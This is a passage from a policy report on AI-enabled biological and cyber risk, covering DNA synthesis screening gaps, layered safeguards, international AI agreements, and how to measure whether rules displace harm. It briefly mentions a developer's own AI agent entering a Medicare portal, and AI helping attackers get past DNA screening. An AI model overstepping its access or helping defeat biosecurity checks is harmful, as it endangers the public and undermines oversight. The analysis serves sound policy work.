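The largest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening. This can displace risk, because a buyer who expects a certified supplier to refuse an order can look for an uncertified one. To close the gap, NTI wants Congress to merge two existing bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law covering every supplier. Major American synthesis companies support legislation for the whole market, which would stop rivals from undercutting them by skipping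 the checks. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

A universal law would still leave technical gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by *Science*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the new US policy on synthetic DNA but warns that someone could split an order into short fragments and buy them from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that laboratories already own benchtop DNA synthesisers. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it. Gronvall adds that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Someone could also carry a sample across a border. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing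 Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, reports that US border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it.

Some of the strongest doubts about screening come from people who promote it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security. They say that new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces make gene-length screening insufficient by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless developers improve them. They had found nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

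Monrad and colleagues' targets for 2030 also show why coverage matters. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen and nine in ten of those catch a particular order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then fails 72% of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can succeed every time. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to keep bad actors from learning which suppliers might let an order through. Such secrecy is hard to reconcile with certification, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else who learns this can look for a lax one among the rest.

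Model safeguards and screening may also fail together. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, determined people can use biological AI tools to evade screening. Suppose model safeguards stop 80% of attempts and screening normally stops 70%. If the two failed independently, 6% of attempts would get through. But if screening stops only 40% of the attempts that get past the safeguards, because those attackers have an AI model helping them, 12% would get through.

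Google DeepMind has built a prototype, SynthID Bio, that marks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, so that DNA suppliers can be more confident about what they ship. Such a mark helps only if the design tool adds it, and someone using an open tool could presumably leave it out.

### Societal resilience

Some layers limit the damage after every earlier one has failed. Bengio and colleagues call this societal resilience and divide it into four functions.

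| Function | Against a cyberattack | Against a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Find and patch weaknesses | Screen DNA orders |
| Absorb | Isolate infected systems and run essential services on backups | Detect the outbreak early, trace contacts and quarantine |
| Recover | Restore data from offline copies | Use stockpiled vaccines, antibiotics and equipment |
| Adapt | Report incidents and learn from them | Strengthen international biosecurity rules |

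Like other defences at the target, these measures work whichever model an attacker used. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), arranges biological defences in a similar sequence: prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Attribution, or working out who was responsible, may deter people who expect to be caught.

There is little evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harm. They can also depend on one another in unexpected ways. For example, after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained late because damaged roads and railways kept staff from reaching work. Funding the measures is also a problem, because the benefits are spread across society and no single company has much reason to pay.

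### The case against adding layers

Each extra layer on the same route removes less harm than the one before. In the first table, the 80% layer removes 80 points out of 100, and the independent 70% layer removes 14. A third independent layer, also 70% effective, would remove about 4 and might cost as much as the second. This is a good reason to stop adding safeguards to a well-covered route, but not to leave another route open.

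Each added check burdens lawful users almost as much as the one before. If three independent checks each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests, together they block nearly 6%. A check that mostly affects suspicious cases, such as asking for identification only when an order contains a dangerous sequence, burdens ordinary users less than one that everyone must pass.

Layers can also make it unclear who is responsible. A model developer may assume that the DNA supplier will catch a dangerous order, while the supplier assumes that the developer has blocked the instructions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that when each organisation reduces hazards only in its own component, nobody may check whether their combined efforts reduce harm. It cites work against child sexual abuse material as a better example, because organisations with different expertise share infrastructure and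 each has a defined role. A government could likewise make one body responsible for the combined result, as well as someone responsible for each layer.

Scarce expertise is probably the most serious practical limit. NIST has to write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both screeners and suppliers, all subject to available funding. It also houses CAISI, which tests AI models. A budget cut or hiring freeze at NIST could therefore weaken model safeguards and DNA screening at once, even though they look like separate layers. Esvelt also expects the new policy to create much more work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

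Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, objects to broad oversight of AI systems. He argues that each fix should target the source of the risk, which is usually a particular capability and the conditions under which people can get it, not the existence of a model. He would set clear rules against specific misuse, and suggests monitoring access to the most sensitive capabilities and perhaps checking the identity of customers who want them.

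Stout mainly criticizes a proposal for licensed private bodies to certify whole AI systems. The companies being certified would pay these bodies, much as companies paid the credit-rating agencies that judged them. Certification would also concentrate oversight in a few intermediaries and could slow the spread of AI tools that defenders need. The effect of Fable 5's new classifier on debugging gives some support to the concern about defenders.

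His principle is compatible with defence in depth. DNA screening is a good example of a targeted fix, and choosing a second rule by the route it covers helps find where risk remains. His argument is weaker as a case against all system-wide oversight, because monitoring customers' access to a capability misses downloaded weights and a developer's own agents, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal.

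### Closing routes across borders

Even if every domestic control works, people may still be able to get what a national rule restricts from abroad. A buyer can order DNA from a foreign supplier, and anyone can download a model published in another country.

Countries may be able to close some of these routes without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American requirements for access to the US market could lead foreign DNA suppliers to adopt screening. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. The American approach depends on suppliers wanting American customers, so it would do much less about a developer that publishes open weights for free.

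That route requires China's cooperation above all, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

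Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the later written statements. By early December the talks had produced channels for discussion and a shared principle, but no published limit on open weights. The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, if both governments use it to warn each other promptly.

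Britain wants a wider agreement. On November 30, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It has four aims:

- People can direct AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
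- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact was still a proposal in early December, with no agreed text. The Prime Minister's Office said the UK's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards will face a technical difficulty as well as a diplomatic one, because governments could commit to human control before anyone knows how to guarantee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

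The aims on reporting and independent checks look easier to put into practice than keeping AI away from bad actors, which would require a common position on open weights. A duty to warn the victims of an incident, for example, could apply across borders. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Waiting could produce rules that more countries share, leaving fewer ways to avoid them by going abroad. But if the talks take a long time, Britain will meanwhile lack both the shared rules and the domestic ones it could have introduced alone.

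## Measuring afterwards whether risk fell or moved

Once a rule is in force, a regulator can check the guesses that justified it. A fall in misuse of the governed model is not enough to show that the rule worked, because the misuse may have moved elsewhere or been falling anyway.

### Comparing three groups

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises evaluators to compare at least three things before and after a measure begins. For a rule on AI, they would be:

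- the governed route, such as attacks made with one company's hosted model
- the likeliest substitutes, such as rival hosted models and open weights
- a control, meaning something similar that the rule does not affect and that displaced users are unlikely to turn to.

The control provides an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. A good one can be hard to find. The shutdown of June 2026 was worldwide, for instance, so no country could serve as a control. Someone evaluating a rule against AI-assisted hacking might use a type of fraud that seldom involves AI, provided that the hacking and the fraud had followed similar trends before the rule.

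Evaluators have to plan from the start to measure displacement. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which uses a policing experiment in Minneapolis as its example, argues that conventional studies are poor at detecting displacement, partly because researchers design them to find the main effect.

### The weighted displacement quotient

In 2003 the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson published a way to compare what a measure prevented with what moved nearby. Their weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) is:

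**WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)**

R is the number of harmful cases on the governed route, D the number on the substitutes and C the number in the control. The letters b and a stand for before and after. Dividing by the control removes any trend that affects all three.

The quotient is worth calculating only if the governed route improved relative to the control, which makes the second bracket negative. A result of zero then means nothing moved. A negative result suggests displacement, and a result below −1 suggests that more harm moved than the rule prevented. A positive result suggests that benefits spread to the substitutes.

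The table uses invented numbers.

| | Cases before | Cases after | Expected without the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governed model | 200 | 100 | 250 | 150 fewer |
| Substitutes | 100 | 165 | 125 | 40 more |
| Control | 400 | 500 | 500 | None |

The control grew by 25%, so the other two would probably have grown by as much. The quotient is (0.33 − 0.25) ÷ (0.20 − 0.50), or about −0.27, which means that about 27% of the prevented harm came back through the substitutes. Without the control, an evaluator would have seen 100 fewer cases on one route and 65 more on the others, and might have concluded that 65% of those cases had moved.

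Bowers and Johnson also suggested a measure called the total net effect, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes. It adds the two differences, counting an increase as negative. Here it is 150 − 40, or 110 fewer cases.

If the evaluator weights each case by the damage it did, the 0.27 is an estimate of d × e in the displacement formula. It does not include l, the harm that follows when defenders lose a tool, so l must be measured separately.

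The quotient is unreliable when the rule had little direct effect. If a rule prevented five cases and the substitutes happened to have ten more that month, the result would be −2, which would suggest that the rule did more harm than good but may be chance. Serious AI incidents are rare enough for this to matter. If they average ten a month, a month with six or fourteen is not unusual.

Missing records also bias the result, usually in the rule's favour. Suppose investigators recognise only half of the cases involving substitutes, because many attackers use downloaded models. The example above would then give −0.13 instead of −0.27, and displacement would look half as large as it was.

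### Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

The best natural experiment on losing an AI service is more than three years old. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the block late that month after OpenAI responded. People in neighbouring countries kept their access, so researchers could use them as a control group.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Its preferred measure of output was the release, a version of a program ready for others to download. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days. Over the next three working days, there was no significant difference from the other countries. Broader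 measures of these users' activity did not change significantly at any point, and users who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

The same two economists then replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured whether each person did any productive work on a given day. They found no significant change overall. Users with newer accounts, whom they treated as less experienced, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. ChatGPT may have been slowing these users down with its mistakes, or simply distracting them. Italian users did close fewer issues (reported problems or tasks), but the evidence for this weakened once the researchers allowed for the number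 of outcomes they had tested.

*Beyond Code* (2025) examined the same block and found that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week, so the sharp fall and quick recovery in the first paper are not a settled result. The findings depended on the sample and on what the researchers counted as output, which is a good reason for an evaluator to choose the main measure before seeing any data.

The evidence that people looked for ways round the block is more consistent. Both papers by Kreitmeir and Raschky use trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. On the first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's country, were 52 points above the estimate on a 100-point scale, and they averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor bridges, the unlisted entry points to an anonymity network,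 rose by nearly 10%, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. The data do not show how many of these people got back into ChatGPT.

These were ordinary users who could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and the block was meant to protect personal data, not to stop attacks. An attacker has more reason to get round a block and may already be hiding their location, so a national block would probably delay them less, though the Italian data can't confirm this. A VPN would not have helped users get round the worldwide shutdown in June 2026, when most of Fable 5's visible users moved to an older Anthropic model.

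### Measures available in 2026

An evaluator today has more data than the Italian researchers had, but none of the usual measures counts harm directly.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Usage shares | Which services paying customers moved to | Attackers look like other customers, downloaded models are missing, and a share can fall while total use grows |
| Incident counts | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Better detection raises the count, and a move to unmonitored models lowers it |
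| Discovered flaws | How much repair work maintainers face | A flaw that a defender finds and fixes counts the same as one that attackers use |
| Exploited flaws | Which flaws attackers have used | The count depends on who is watching, and one flaw may have ten victims or a million |

The record of software flaws in 2026 illustrates the last two. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number catalogued passed 100,000 by mid-November. *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that this was more than double the figure for 2025. Over the same period, the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4% (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, Clubic, 2026).

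The number of flaws attackers use can rise even when the share they use stays level or falls. If attackers use 1.4% of 50,000 flaws, they use 700. If the total doubles to 100,000 and the share stays the same, they use 1,400. If the share falls to 1%, they still use 1,000, 43% more than before.

This calculation may exaggerate the rise. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, presents the two totals as "two counts, never one ratio". More organisations can now issue the official identifiers, so the number of recorded flaws has grown partly for administrative reasons. The catalogues of exploited flaws also date each flaw from when it was listed rather than when attacks on it began, so this year's list can include flaws that became public years ago.

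Two direct counts of exploited flaws have risen more slowly. One comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), whose figures Woollacott (2026) summarises in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. The other comes from Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues.

| Count of exploited flaws | Monthly average, 2025 | Monthly average, January to August 2026 | Increase |
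|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10.5 | 18 | 71% |
| Zero Day Clock | 71 | 84 | 19% |

Both counts went up, so the steady share did hide an increase. But the size of the increase differs widely between them, and one includes more than four times as many exploited flaws as the other. An evaluator who switched sources halfway through could get a very different trend.

Some of the growth may reflect better monitoring. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) quotes a VulnCheck report that counted 118 organisations that were each the first to report an exploited flaw in 2025. One of the largest increases came from CrowdSec itself, a security company whose data VulnCheck had only recently begun to use.

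Other attacks never reach the official lists. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, a free medical records program. Its report, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026), describes more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws in 23 days. None of OpenEMR's flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so the number of attacks is also a poor measure of the number of attackers.

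Counting published attack code is no better. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's reviewers often find fake exploits generated with AI. Their most common reason for rejecting a GitHub project is that it contains no attack code.

AI's role is also difficult to isolate. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) describes VulnCheck research showing that, as of July 2026, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. A VulnCheck researcher took this to mean that AI was, for the moment, helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But attackers can also use AI on flaws that humans found, and an evaluator who tracked only AI-discovered flaws would miss this. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what a repair fixed, as Greig (2026)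 reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double*. That would fit the small rise in zero-days, from eight to 11 a month.

A fairer comparison gives every flaw the same amount of time. By November, a flaw published in January has had ten months to attract attackers, while one published in October has had a few weeks. Zero Day Clock therefore also calculates how many of every 10,000 flaws are attacked within 90 days of publication. The number of records still affects this rate, but older flaws no longer have more time to be counted.

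Where harm is too rare or too well hidden to count, a regulator can pay testers to attempt the same harmless simulated attack by each route, before and after the rule takes effect. The time and money they need would show whether the rule had made attacks harder, but not how many real attackers gave up.

### Compliance as a measure

A regulator who lacks data on harm may count compliance instead, such as the number of companies that have adopted a risk framework. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tested how far such compliance might go towards reducing risk, using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

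They asked GPT-5.5 to play four people at a lender, from a senior executive to the person running the AI system. Each time, it had to use the framework to deal with one of three problems, such as a possible bias against a protected group. The lender's AI was either a conventional model that scored loan applicants or a language model that helped staff assess them. They ran each combination five times, and a language model scored the 120 responses.

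One score was for "governance translatability", which measures whether work done under the framework can travel through the organisation and lead to a decision. It has four parts:

- turning the framework into tasks suited to the role
- identifying who is responsible for what
- giving people at other levels information they can use
- reaching somebody with the authority to act, and getting the decision back to those who must carry it out.

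Each of the four parts received 0, 1 or 2, and the lowest became the overall score, so good paperwork could not make up for a lack of authority. A response was strong only if all four parts scored 2. The scorer credited risk reduction separately, and only if there was a specific way the action would make harm less likely or less severe.

Of the 120 responses, 57 had strong governance translatability. Full credit for risk reduction went to 22 of those 57 and to none of the other 63. All 30 responses from the senior executive had strong governance translatability, compared with three of the 30 from the person running the system. Of the 60 responses about the scoring model, 17 got full credit for risk reduction, compared with five of the 60 about the language model.

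The 22 responses described a plausible reduction in risk. No real lender or borrower was affected, so the result does not mean that 39% of well-run compliance programmes work. The zero among the other 63 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring rules treated risk reduction as following from useful governance. Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge that they studied simulated people in one industry and that nobody has validated their scoring. Still, their distinction is useful to a regulator, who can ask a company which decision each report changed and how that decision made harm less likely.

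### What to fix before a rule takes effect

A regulator who chooses how to measure risk after seeing the results can nearly always find a measure that improved, so the regulator should publish four choices in advance. The examples are for an imaginary rule requiring companies to screen requests to their hosted models for help with cyberattacks, and the thresholds are only illustrations.

| Choice | What to write down | Example |
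|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The main measure of harm, its source, its level before the rule, and the control | Losses from intrusions over the previous 12 months, with a type of fraud that seldom involves AI as the control |
| Substitutes to watch | Each likely substitute, who will supply the data, and when to update the list | Hosted models outside the rule, open weights and ordinary hacking tools, with a review after every major release |
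| Time window | An early date and a later one, with equal periods before and after | One month, to catch quick switching, and 12 months, by which time open models may have caught up |
| Failure | The result that would lead to a change in the rule, and what happens if the data are unclear | A total net effect of zero or less, or a WDQ below −0.5, after 12 months; if the data are unclear, the rule lapses unless the regulator publishes a reason to keep it |
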